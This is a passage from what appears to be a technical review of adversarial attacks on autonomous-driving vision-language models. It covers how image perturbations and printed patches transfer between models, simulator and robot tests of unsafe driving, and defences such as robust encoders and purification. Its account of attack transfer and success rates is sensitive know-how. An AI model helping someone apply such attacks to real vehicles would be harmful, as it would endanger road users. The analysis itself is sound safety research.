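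*Revisiting CroPA* notes that the fusion method strongly affects how well an attacker can control the output, so it compares different architectures by untargeted success, where any wrong answer counts. *VEAttack* attacks both LLaVA-1.5, which uses a projection, and OpenFlamingo, which uses a resampler, but their language models also differ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the fusion method.

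The driving evidence is no clearer. Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD each use a different fusion method, and transferred patches produced the unsafe advice in 58% to 74% of frames across all three. The differences in fusion didn't stop the attack, but they may have weakened it. The two DriveLM variants in AutoTrust differ in fusion, encoder and language model at once, and their average accuracy fell by only 0.1 and 0.6 points under the transferred attack, which is too little to show which part matters.

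### Image resolution and number of frames

A perturbation loses fine detail when the victim model shrinks the image. If the victim averages each three-by-three block of pixels into one, and the nine changes are each +ε or −ε at random, their average is typically only ε/3 in size. Changes with the same sign across the block keep their full size. An attack that relies on detail at the substitute's resolution can therefore fail on a victim with a smaller input, even if the two encoders are otherwise alike.

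Encoders also divide the resized image into square patches of different sizes. The patches are 16 pixels wide in TCL, the image-text model that Bin Jahlan and colleagues used for their spatial stage, and 14 pixels wide in the CLIP encoder in Dolphins. At equal image size, the two grids line up only every 112 pixels, so a perturbation fitted to one grid may cross the patch borders of the other. Bin Jahlan and colleagues computed their perturbation at five image scales to improve transfer, but they tested only the effects of the perturbation budget and the number of steps, not the effect of the scales. There seems to be no controlled study of how resolution affects transfer between VLMs.

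Input resolution may greatly affect transfer in the patch study. Fernandez and colleagues recorded frames 1,920 pixels wide, and the crosswalk patch took up 5% to 7% of that width at the decisive distance. If a victim model resizes the whole frame to a width of 224 pixels, the usual input width for CLIP ViT-L/14, the patch shrinks to between 11 and 16 pixels wide, about one square of the encoder's grid. Hardly any of its computed pattern would survive, though a larger input would preserve more. All three models received the same camera image, but resizing may have changed the patch differently for each, and the researchers don't report the encoders' input sizes.

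With video models, the attacker also has to alter the frames that the victim model processes. Bin Jahlan and colleagues perturbed up to 60 frames per clip, which was enough to cover their nuScenes scenes of about 40 frames but left many frames clean in the longer BDD100K clips. The spatial stage succeeded more often on nuScenes than on BDD100K for Video-LLaVA (58% vs. 33%) and Qwen2.5-VL (65% vs. 45%), which the researchers attribute to the shorter scenes. For Dolphins, however, it succeeded less often on nuScenes (38% vs. 47%), so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

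The tests between DriveLM and Dolphins are no more conclusive. DriveLM reads one image and Dolphins reads video, which could explain why perturbations made on DriveLM did less damage in the 2024 test than those made on Dolphins. But in the re-run, ADvLM's perturbations did more damage when they were made on DriveLM, although the number of frames each model reads had not changed.

### The language model

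A shared language model helped little in the LLaVA experiment, where the attack was in the image, but it may help more when the attack is written as text. Gupta and colleagues computed text prompts that made models in the Prismatic family, a set of general VLMs built from common parts, produce forbidden output. The success rate of a single attack on other models ranged from 0% to 100%, with some indication that attacks transferred better to models that shared the substitute's language model.

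This difference is expected because a text prompt enters a shared language model directly and in the same form, while an image first passes through the encoder and the fusion module, which may turn it into different vectors in each victim model. In earlier work, image attacks with the same aim transferred little or not at all between Prismatic models, even when researchers computed them on eight models at once. Shared components therefore don't ensure transfer when the attacker needs a specific kind of answer.

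No driving study has tested transfer between two models that share a language model but not an encoder. For driving VLMs, the claim that the language model matters less than the encoder rests on theory and on the experiment with LLaVA.

### Driving fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on driving data could reduce transfer whether the tuned model is the victim or the substitute. If fine-tuning changes the victim's encoder, a perturbation computed on the original encoder works less well against the victim. *MAA* (2025) argues that a perturbation made on a fine-tuned substitute tends to concentrate on features and image regions specific to that model and so transfers less well.

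Much of this depends on whether the developers changed the encoder. Dolphins' developers kept its CLIP encoder frozen, so driving training cannot have removed a weakness in the encoder and could only have changed how the rest of the model responds. Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues, who observed in their work on VLATTACK, an attack on general image-text models, that models fine-tuned for a task inherit the vulnerabilities of their pre-trained visual encoder.

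The driving studies seem to disagree about how robust Dolphins is. Bin Jahlan and colleagues call it the most robust of their three victim models and suggest that specialising in driving may protect a model, but Wang and colleagues rank it among the least robust of their six.

Both descriptions overstate the data. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, five victim models answered the same Dolphins questions. Dolphins lost 10.2 points, against 9.4 for InstructBLIP and 8.6 for LLaVA. Given the published spreads, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Only GPT-4o, which lost more, and MiniGPT-4, which lost less, clearly differ from the others. Dolphins was therefore about as vulnerable as two general models, which is still hard to reconcile with the idea that training on driving data protects a model.

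The video study's results for Dolphins are also inconsistent. The attack succeeded least often against Dolphins when it used both stages together, but most often when it used only the spatial stage, on BDD100K. Subtracting the FGSM success rates from the spatial-stage rates, as a rough allowance for ordinary variation, leaves 29 percentage points for Dolphins, 10 for Qwen2.5-VL and 7 for Video-LLaVA.

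Stereotyped answers are probably the main reason for its apparent robustness, because the study measures success by word overlap. Suppose every answer from a model contains t fixed words, such as "In this video, the car is", and c words that describe the scene. If the attack replaces all the descriptive words with new ones, the overlap is

t / (t + 2c)

If an attack changes every descriptive word in an answer, the overlap falls below the study's threshold of 0.5 only when the answer has fewer than twice as many fixed words as descriptive ones. A model that uses eight fixed words and four descriptive ones would have an overlap of exactly 0.5, so the attack would count as a failure even though every descriptive word had changed. A general model that phrases each answer afresh would cross the threshold much sooner. Bin Jahlan and colleagues print Dolphins answers that open with the same phrase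 before and after the attack, and they note that the model has learned a driving vocabulary.

The choice of substitute may also have kept the Dolphins rate low. TCL shares its architecture with ALBEF, and when Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP with ALBEF as the substitute, the damage to Dolphins fell from 10.2 to 4.9 points. But they made this comparison only on Dolphins, so it's unclear whether the substitute matters as much for general models. The substitute for the temporal stage, LanguageBind, extends the same type of CLIP encoder that Dolphins uses, yet that stage added nothing on BDD100K, so the choice of substitute is at best part of the explanation.

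The easiest way to settle the dispute would be to rescore the saved answers from the video study, which requires no new attack. Human readers or a judge could mark whether the two answers in each pair describe different traffic situations. If the gap between Dolphins and the general models disappeared, the metric had caused it. If it remained, the next step would be to test the models on black images, because a model that makes little use of the camera input also gives stable answers.

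### The OpenFlamingo pattern

Another possible explanation for Dolphins' results is that it builds on OpenFlamingo, an open general VLM. MMGPT, one of the general VLMs attacked in the 2024 ADvLM study, is usually described as building on OpenFlamingo too. When Zhang and colleagues used ADvLM to compute perturbations on DriveLM, these two models' scores fell the least. Dolphins lost 7% of its clean score and MMGPT lost 18%, compared with 30% to 37% for GPT-4V, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA.

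OpenFlamingo's learned gates plausibly affect transfer because they control how strongly the resampler's output influences the language model. Small gate values would weaken any disturbance from the camera, but they would also make the model less responsive to the road.

But Dolphins was tested on its own video benchmark and MMGPT on DriveLM's questions about single images, so a 7% loss on one can't be ranked against an 18% loss on the other. The comparison among the four general models is fairer because they were all tested on the same questions. The table compares MMGPT's drop with the average drop of the other three.

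| Attack | MMGPT | Average of LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4V | MMGPT's drop as share of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from DriveLM | 1.8 | 5.7 | 31% |
| PGD from DriveLM | 4.3 | 10.7 | 40% |
| ADvLM from DriveLM | 8.2 | 16.1 | 51% |
| AttackVLM | 7.4 | 14.8 | 50% |
| AnyAttack | 6.6 | 15.6 | 42% |

MMGPT's performance fell the least under all five attacks, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack, which don't use a driving model as their substitute. The smaller drop is therefore more likely due to MMGPT itself than to a mismatch between it and DriveLM. MMGPT may be robust to perturbed images, or it may use the image less when answering these questions.

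Other results are evidence against a general OpenFlamingo effect. In the 2025 re-run, ADvLM lowered scores on the Dolphins benchmark by 6.4 points for Dolphins and by less than one point for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. In AutoTrust, Dolphins lost more accuracy to the transferred attack than the other driving models did, and a white-box attack removed nearly all of its accuracy. The resampler and gates therefore don't prevent a strong perturbation from affecting the answer. Testing OpenFlamingo, MMGPT and Dolphins on the same single-image questions, alongside a few models with other designs, would show whether any pattern remains.

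### Overlap in training data

AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G differ in size but share a training recipe, so the transfer between them is consistent with the theory that models trained on similar images learn similar fragile features. Architecture could also explain the transfer, because both models belong to the same family. Nobody seems to have tested transfer between VLMs while varying only the proportion of training images they share.

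There is even less evidence about the effect of shared driving recordings. DriveLM was trained on nuScenes and CARLA, and Dolphins on BDD-X, so the main pair of models has no driving dataset in common. Attacks still transferred between them, which shows that shared recordings aren't necessary for transfer. Whether they would increase it is unknown, and if the encoder is frozen, they could affect transfer only through the later parts of the model.

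Transfer may also depend on whether the victim model has already seen the test clips. BDD-X annotates recordings from the same Berkeley project as BDD100K, so Dolphins may have trained on some of the BDD100K videos that Bin Jahlan and colleagues attacked, but not on their nuScenes scenes. The full attack's success rates against Dolphins were almost equal on the two datasets (46% and 47%), while its rates against the two general models were 12 points higher on nuScenes than on BDD100K. Familiarity with the clips could be one reason for the difference, but the datasets' clips also differ in length.

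### An experiment that could separate the causes

Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because the models usually differ in encoder, language model and training data all at once. Fernandez and colleagues tested three models, which form only three pairs. Any property that Dolphins and LeapVAD share and OmniDrive lacks could explain the results as well as the encoder does. Adding more finished models would help only if some of them differed from each other in a single part.

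A factorial experiment avoids this by building every combination. The following invented transfer rates show the principle with two factors.

| Encoder | Driving recordings | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 80% |
| Same | Different | 70% |
| Different | Same | 30% |
| Different | Different | 20% |

Sharing the encoder adds 50 points here, and sharing the recordings adds 10. A study of finished models might include only the cases in the top and bottom rows, so it would show a 60-point gap without showing how much came from the encoder and how much from the recordings.

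For driving VLMs, a practical version would combine two encoders, two fusion modules, two language models and two collections of driving recordings, which gives 16 models. Training each combination twice from different random starting weights makes 32. The repeats are necessary because they provide pairs of models that match in every factor without being the same model, and these show the most transfer one could expect from shared design and data. The tester would then compute perturbations on each model, try them on the other 31, and fit an equation of this kind to the 992 results:

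damage = strength of the substitute + fragility of the victim + a · same encoder + b · same fusion + c · same language model + d · same recordings

Each "same" term is 1 if the two models match in that respect and 0 otherwise. The first two terms prevent one fragile victim from making every substitute look similar to it. The equation should also include combined terms, since a shared language model may matter only when the encoders match too. The 992 results come from only 32 models and are not independent, so the margins of error have to reflect the number of models.

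All victims would need the same scenes, questions, image size, number of frames and perturbation budget. The tester should run the experiment twice, once with attacks on the complete model and once with attacks on the encoder alone. Encoder-only attacks on models with the same frozen encoder produce the same perturbation, so any difference in damage must come from the later parts of the victims. The training compute is manageable if the large components stay frozen. The DriveLM baseline, for example, trains only 0.3% of its parameters. A smaller follow-up could unfreeze the encoder in half of the models to measure the effect of fine-tuning it.

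The downloaded encoders in this design differ in both architecture and training images, so the design can't separate the effects of the two. To do that, researchers would have to train small encoders from scratch, using two architectures and training each on two image collections that don't overlap. Training more encoders on collections that share half their images would show whether transfer rises gradually with overlap. However, small encoders may not behave like those in current driving models.

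Existing models can be used to test how driving fine-tuning affects transfer without training new ones. OpenFlamingo and Dolphins form one pair, and BLIP-2 and the main DriveLM baseline form another. Within each pair, most of the architecture is the same and driving training is the main difference. The tester would apply identical perturbations to both models and score only questions that both answer correctly with the real image but incorrectly with a black one. This restriction matters because a general model may answer too few driving questions correctly for a perturbation to lower its accuracy much.

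## From wrong answers to wrong driving: simulator and vehicle tests

A driving VLM can answer worse under attack and still drive just as well. For example, a perturbation could make it miscount the parked cars, but the count may not affect which manoeuvre is right. Nearly all the transfer results so far concern answers, so what they mean for safety depends on how closely answers and driving are linked.

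### Whether answers predict driving

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares 15 VLMs on 14,000 driving questions and on 100 driving scenarios in CARLA. The rank correlations between answering and driving range from 0.42 to 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With only 15 models, the lowest value is not clearly different from zero. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 came second to last on the questions but seventh in driving, ahead of the 8-billion version. But at least nine of the models scored below 1.3 in driving, apparently out of 100, so their order may mean little.

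Training experiments suggest a closer link between answering questions and driving. In *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (2025), researchers trained several general VLMs on questions about driving scenes, then had them steer a simulated car, a task not included in the training. All of them completed more of their routes and left the road less often than before the training.

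Tests of planned paths may predict driving better than tests of answers. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop score for planned paths and closed-loop driving, but across only eight systems. Within that score, progress along the route predicted driving better (0.83) than collisions (0.45).

None of these studies involved an attack, and the link between a model's answers and its driving might not hold under one. An attack might change a model's phrasing but not its steering, or change its steering without affecting anything a benchmark tests. Finding out requires attacking a model while it drives.

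### How CARLA scores a drive

CARLA's public leaderboard uses three measures. Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1, and each collision, red-light violation or similar offence multiplies it by a factor below 1, so a high infraction score is good despite its name. The driving score combines the two:

driving score = route completion × infraction score

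The leaderboard calculates the driving score for each route and then averages over routes. Suppose a car finishes one route with an infraction score of 0.5 and covers 20% of another without an infraction. Its driving scores are 50 and 20, which average 35. Multiplying the average route completion (60) by the average infraction score (0.75) would give 45, so readers can't recompute a published driving score from the other two averages.

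A car can have low route completion without driving dangerously. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked the driving model SimLingo on ten CARLA routes, all of which it completed without an infraction when not under attack. Under NCF, an attack that shifts the image's colours, route completion fell to 0% because the car never started moving, and it had no collisions. Under FGSM, the car still covered 42% of its routes but had 2.7 collisions on average. NCF therefore ranks as the stronger attack by route completion or driving score, although only FGSM caused collisions. A test report needs to include the individual types of failure as well as the overall scores.

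### CAD's transfer to LMDrive

Wang and colleagues tested CAD, which computes its perturbations on CLIP, against LMDrive in CARLA. This seems to be the only published closed-loop test in which a whole-image perturbation transfers to a driving VLM. LMDrive's average driving score over three runs fell 19%, from 49.29 to 39.99. In one example, the car drove straight on clean images but turned left into a fence under attack.

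The table compares this result with the ten rival attacks and shows how much the same attacks lowered answer scores. ZOO is a query method in two variants. SGA and VLPAttack normally alter image and text together, but here they altered only the image.

| Attack | LMDrive driving score | Drop on LMDrive | Drop on Dolphins (answers) | Drop on DriveLM (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.29 ± 0.53 | – | – | – |
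| CAD | 39.99 ± 0.85 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| SGA | 42.92 ± 2.16 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ZOO-Adam | 44.09 ± 4.79 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| VLPAttack | 44.22 ± 4.04 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| FGSM | 45.54 ± 3.66 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| AttackVLM | 46.74 ± 3.56 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| AnyAttack | 46.91 ± 2.49 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| ADvLM | 46.99 ± 3.85 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| ZOO-Newton | 47.12 ± 2.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
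| AdvClip | 47.43 ± 0.55 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| PGD | 47.53 ± 0.99 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

CAD does the most damage in every column, but its ten rivals rank very differently on driving than on answers. Among them, AnyAttack did the most damage to answers on both question-answering models but ranked only sixth in the simulator, while SGA ranked first in the simulator and near the bottom on answers. The rivals' rank correlation between damage to driving and damage to answers is −0.35 for Dolphins and −0.15 for DriveLM. On this evidence, an attack's effect on one model's answers doesn't help predict its effect on another model's driving.

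But this is weak evidence against a link between answers and driving, because LMDrive is a different model from the two that answered the questions, and three runs are few for a simulator with random traffic. If the published spreads are standard deviations, pooling them across all twelve rows gives about 2.9 points, and two rows must differ by about 4.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that standard, only CAD, SGA, ZOO-Adam and VLPAttack clearly lowered the driving score, and CAD's lead of 2.9 points over SGA could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the changed ranking to the instability of the simulation.

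CAD's own effect passes the test comfortably, but the clean runs' driving scores varied by only 0.53 points, which is misleadingly small. Clean route completion was 59.32 ± 6.69 and the clean infraction score was 0.86 ± 0.07. If these two had varied independently, the driving score would have varied by about seven points. The car must have committed more infractions in the runs where it got further, so the two effects almost cancelled out. With three runs, such a close match is partly luck.

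Under CAD, route completion fell by 4.7 points to 54.59, a drop smaller than the spread of the clean runs. The simulator data therefore don't establish the loss of route completion that Bin Jahlan and colleagues credit CAD with showing. The infraction score fell from 0.86 to 0.77, which accounts for slightly more of the drop in driving score. Wang and colleagues do not break the infractions down by type, so readers can't tell whether LMDrive ran red lights, as CAD's false captions are meant to make it do, or drove less steadily.

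The rival attacks lowered the driving score by 3.3 points on average, and random noise of the same size might do as much. If so, about six points of CAD's reduction would be due to the perturbation it computed on CLIP. According to the paper, the attack acts on the camera images every 50 frames. This could mean that CAD altered one frame in 50, or that it computed a new perturbation every 50 frames and applied it to all the frames in between. LMDrive would be far more fragile in the first case.

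### ADvLM in the simulator

Zhang and colleagues had already attacked LMDrive in CARLA with ADvLM, using a shorter set of routes and five runs per attack. The infraction score fell from 0.787 to 0.599, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.83 to 2.95, and collisions with fixed objects rose from 1.99 to 6.87. The paper does not give a unit for the collision figures, though CARLA's leaderboard normally counts infractions per kilometre. The attacker had LMDrive's weights and gradients in this test, and Zhang and colleagues state that they ran their black-box tests only on recorded scenes, so these figures do not measure transfer.

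Two attacks in the same results table are black-box by design. AttackVLM left the infraction score at 0.775 and AnyAttack at 0.780, both almost the same as on clean images. Both attacks also had small effects in the later CAD study. Together, these results suggest that attacks made without access to LMDrive often do little to its driving, and that CAD is an exception.

The published measures do not include route completion or the driving score, so it is unclear how far the car got under each attack or whether ADvLM lowered the driving score by more than CAD's 19%.

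### Small robots and a test vehicle

Wang and colleagues also tested CAD on two small commercial robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a track they had built. Dolphins took the camera image as input and gave commands such as "Keep going straight", which the language model LLaMA converted into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers placed printed patches on a model stop sign and on a second robot that served as an obstacle. Each robot drove three routes, three times with patches and three times without. A run counted as a success if the robot finished its route without a collision.

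| Robot | Successful runs without patches | Successful runs with patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Total | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

If the 36 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 experiments. Runs on the same route are probably not independent, but the number of successes fell for all six combinations of robot and route. The paper's abstract describes the result as a 61% drop in route completion, but the figure is a drop of 61 percentage points in the share of successful runs, so it can't be compared with CARLA's route completion.

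The patches evidently made the robots fail, but the reason is less clear. The main text reports no runs with a random or plain patch of the same size, so the patches may have worked partly by hiding the stop sign or making the obstacle look less like a vehicle. The lack of such a control mattered less in the simulator study by Fernandez and colleagues, because the patches were on advertising panels and covered nothing the car had to see.

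The robot tests also favoured transfer, because Dolphins has a CLIP encoder like the substitute model's. More than a quarter of the runs failed even without patches, so the tests don't show how the patches would affect a more competent driving model.

In their vehicle test, Zhang and colleagues ran Dolphins on a prototype autonomous vehicle, told it to go straight, and added ADvLM's noise directly to the digital camera input. The vehicle left its intended path in 7 of 10 runs with the noise and none of 10 without it. They changed nothing in the scene, so the test shows what could happen if an attacker already had access to the vehicle's software. It probably doesn't show transfer. They don't name the model used to compute the noise for this test, but it was presumably Dolphins itself, since they limited their black-box tests to recorded scenes.

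In two of the seven deviations, the vehicle gave a warning and braked within half a second. The paper doesn't explain what triggered the braking, or whether the vehicle braked later in the other five.

### Between an answer and a vehicle's motion

The robots carried out Dolphins' commands with only a second language model in between. They had radar, but the published description doesn't mention using it for the driving task. A road vehicle would normally have several layers between a VLM's answer and the wheels, each of which might stop an error.

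Before the car can act, software has to turn the model's answer into a command. An attack that destroys too much of the scene can produce an answer that no software can use. To avoid this, ADVEDM, an attack described by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, changes single objects and leaves the rest of the scene intact. An unusable answer would score zero in a question-answering test, but on the road it might make the car stop or keep its last command, depending on the car's design.

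A planner then turns the command into a path. If it checks the path against a map and a separate list of detected objects, it can reject "turn right" when there is a barrier on the right, but not every planner does this. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four planners that have no language model. They score a fixed set of candidate paths and follow the best one, with no safety check afterwards. White-box perturbations of 8 brightness levels on the front camera caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. The attacks hardly transferred between different families of planner, so a vehicle that combines a VLM with an unrelated planner may be harder to attack through a substitute than tests of either part alone suggest.

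Other sensors help only if the system relies on them when their data conflicts with the camera's. LMDrive also receives lidar data, which CAD did not alter, but its driving score still fell.

Emergency braking usually runs separately from the main driving software, often with radar. Noise added to the VLM's copy of the image would not reach it, and a printed pattern has little effect on radar. Emergency braking could therefore prevent many collisions with a vehicle ahead. But it would not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction or drifting off the road, because there is no obstacle to detect.

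Because of these layers, an attack success rate can't be read as a crash rate. In an invented example, a patch produces dangerous advice in 65% of encounters, the planner rejects half of that advice, and emergency braking catches four fifths of the rest, so dangerous motion follows in 6.5% of encounters. Real layers may fail together, for instance when the planner's object detector relies on the same vision encoder as the VLM. No transfer study on driving VLMs seems to have measured how much dangerous motion these layers prevent.

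### Transfer to vision-language-action models

Newer vision-language-action models produce the driving path directly, without converting a written answer into a command. One of them, SimLingo, builds on the general VLM InternVL2 and has a driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between SimLingo and TransFuser, an older driving model that combines a camera with lidar and has no language model. They used recorded simulator scenes and counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. Their own attack, AFM, uses an image generator to keep the changes hard to see. The table gives success rates in percent, and the white-box rates are for SimLingo's daytime scenes and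 TransFuser's common scenes.

| Attack | SimLingo, white-box | SimLingo, transferred from TransFuser | TransFuser, white-box | TransFuser, transferred from SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.5 | 47.2 | 89.7 | 8.4 |
| PGD | 95.5 | 50.7 | 92.0 | 8.4 |
| DiffAttack | 60.0 | 48.4 | 60.1 | 12.6 |
| PerC-AL | 71.4 | 45.8 | 97.1 | 3.4 |
| NCF | 32.3 | 45.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| AFM | 87.1 | 46.7 | 88.2 | 12.8 |

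Transfer success rates on SimLingo are high but suspiciously similar. All six transferred attacks succeeded in 45% to 51% of cases, while the white-box rates on SimLingo range from 32% to 95%. NCF even did better after transfer than with direct access. One possible reason is that SimLingo planned poorly on the transferred images, which came from TransFuser's dataset, even without the perturbations. The transfer results include no success rate for clean images or random noise, so they don't show how much of the 45% to 51% the perturbations caused.

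In the other direction, at most 13% of attacks transferred to TransFuser. Its lidar may have helped, but that can't be the whole explanation, because white-box attacks on the camera image alone succeeded in up to 97% of cases. The low transfer rate doesn't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that any driving model containing a transformer remains highly susceptible to AFM.

Their closed-loop test on SimLingo appears to use perturbations computed on SimLingo itself, and the October 2026 study by Bin Jahlan and colleagues scores only written descriptions. Nobody seems to have published a closed-loop transfer test on a vision-language-action driving model. SimLingo would suit such a test better than LMDrive did. It completed all ten of its clean routes without an infraction, so a tester could attribute almost any failure to the altered images. LMDrive covered only 59% of its routes even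 without an attack.

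## Measures that reduce transfer

To cause harm, a transferred perturbation must reach the victim model's vision encoder intact, shift the encoder's vectors, change the model's answer and escape the car's other checks. Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder, and adversarial training makes the encoder less sensitive to it. Voting outweighs a wrong answer with answers from other models, and a consistency check flags camera input as unreliable. Few researchers have tested these defences with transferred perturbations on a driving VLM, so much of the evidence comes from white-box attacks on general models.

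### Robust vision encoders

Developers usually make an encoder robust by taking a trained CLIP model and continuing its training on perturbed images. They look for the weights that minimise

average over images of ( largest loss that any perturbation within ε can cause )

In practice, PGD approximates the largest loss, and the developer recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. The methods differ in what they count as loss. TeCoA trains the encoder to match a perturbed picture with its correct class name. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels:

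FARE loss = ‖ V(x + δ) − V₀(x) ‖²

Here V₀ is the original CLIP encoder and V is the encoder being trained. Because V's vectors stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put V into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) instead pass a clean and a perturbed copy of each image through twin encoders and train the encoders to produce similar outputs.

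*Robust CLIP* reports that attacks with a budget of 4/255 moved ordinary CLIP's vectors by an average squared distance of 904. The same attack budget moved the vectors of the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 by an average of 82, which is less than a third as far in unsquared distance.

This smoothness protects against transfer because the size of the victim's gradient limits the damage from a perturbation made on any substitute model, and adversarial training shrinks that gradient. A white-box attacker could also choose any transferred perturbation, so if no permitted perturbation moves the vectors far, a transferred one can't either. But this holds only up to the tested budget of 4/255, and the driving studies used 0.1, which is more than six times larger.

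In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles with Vision-Language Models*, Fime, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP on descriptions of driving scenes and found Sim-CLIP the most robust. Two of them, Hossain and Imteaj, also developed Sim-CLIP. The ranking can't be taken as evidence about transfer, because describing the attacks as targeted and untargeted gives the attacker's aim but not the model used to compute the perturbations.

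A separate team got a different ranking in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where it retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP for larger images and put each into LLaVA. The table gives accuracy in percent under white-box attacks at 8/255, averaged over four question sets. The last column gives clean accuracy on the set that requires reading text in the picture.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Standard attack | Stronger attack | Reading text, clean |
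|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 24.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

Sim-CLIP did worse than FARE in every average, although it did better on two of the four question sets under the stronger attack. With 500 images per set, the gap under that attack is too small to show which is better. Both encoders lost much of CLIP's ability to read text, which is a serious drawback for a model that has to obey road signs.

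AdvXLCLIP-L largely avoids this drawback. Its developers trained it on perturbed images from a web-scale collection of captioned pictures instead of modifying an already trained CLIP model. Adding adversarial training of LLaVA's other parts raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 30.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered clean accuracy to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero, so developers have to start with a robust encoder.

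Other recent methods still fine-tune CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports a gain of 1.4 percentage points over FARE in question answering at 8/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes its training perturbations using descriptions richer than class names, so that the perturbations depend less on exact wording. Neither paper's comparisons used driving questions with transferred perturbations.

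An encoder that resists adversarial noise may still do badly on unusual scenes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests of natural variation, which included visual question answering. A developer who switches to a robust encoder should therefore retest the driving model on scenes with rain, glare and rare objects.

### Purification and compression

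*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test, because it used published images that Wang and colleagues had attacked through CLIP. The test covered seven defences on Dolphins. Among them, JPEG compression discards fine detail, total variation minimisation and median smoothing blur it, and bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels. NRP is a trained network that removes perturbations, and AAA filters extreme outputs.

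The NutVLM method first classifies an image as clean, patched, or perturbed all over. It covers patches in grey. For whole-image noise, it leaves the image unchanged and uses CLIP to compute extra words for the prompt.

| Defence | Score, clean images | Score, strongest attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.03 | 40.86 | 4.17 |
| JPEG compression | 43.20 | 39.25 | 3.95 |
| Total variation minimisation | 38.15 | 34.20 | 3.95 |
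| Median smoothing | 45.25 | 40.05 | 5.20 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 45.10 | 40.60 | 4.50 |
| NRP | 45.55 | 40.75 | 4.80 |
| AAA | 45.05 | 40.45 | 4.60 |
| NutVLM | 46.83 | 41.74 | 5.09 |

Under the strongest attack, Dolphins scored lower with six of the seven defences than with no defence. The seventh, NutVLM, raised the score by 0.9 points under attack but by 1.8 on clean images, so the attack lowered the score more with NutVLM than without it. The words NutVLM adds to the prompt may help Dolphins score better on attacked and clean images alike.

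The attacks also did little damage for a defense to repair. The strongest attack lowered the undefended score by 4.2 points in this test, compared with 9.3 points at the largest published budget in the test by Wang and colleagues. Peng and colleagues averaged five trials but did not report the spread, and scores on Dolphins varied by about a point between runs in the earlier study.

Masking patches worked better. On traffic-sign images, NutVLM raised the judge score by 2.8 to 6.4 points across the four attack levels and by 0.5 points on clean images. Among the attack levels, the gain was smallest for the strongest, probably because a large grey mask also hides part of the sign. The 4.89% improvement in the paper's abstract equals the sum of two average gains, 1.06 points for whole-image attacks and 3.83 points for patches, so it is not the result of a single test.

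Wang and colleagues made the attack without knowing about NutVLM, and nobody optimised a new perturbation against the defence, although Peng and colleagues call the attack adaptive. But the defender could adapt to the attack. The published settings for the prompt correction are the ones that gave the peak score of 41.74, which is also the final result reported. The gain would probably be smaller on new attacks.

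Adding random noise looks more promising in white-box tests. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, noise raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked images from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. It also raised the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean images' vectors from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence held against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but not against a fully white-box adaptive attacker.

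Adding noise may help less against transferred perturbations. A perturbation that still works on a different model has already withstood a larger change than a little noise, especially if the attacker randomly resized the image while computing it. Testing this would only require adding noise to the published images that were perturbed using CLIP.

More elaborate purifiers also use noise. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) adds noise to the attacked image and refines the image guided by the model's attention on randomly altered copies. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) removes noise with a generative model and looks for the shortest run that is enough to purify the image. A purifier for driving must also avoid adding or erasing a distant pedestrian, an error that an average caption score may not reveal.

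### Voting among different models

A vote leaves each model as fragile as before and relies on the others to overrule a wrong answer. Suppose three models each give the dangerous answer in 60% of frames. If their failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

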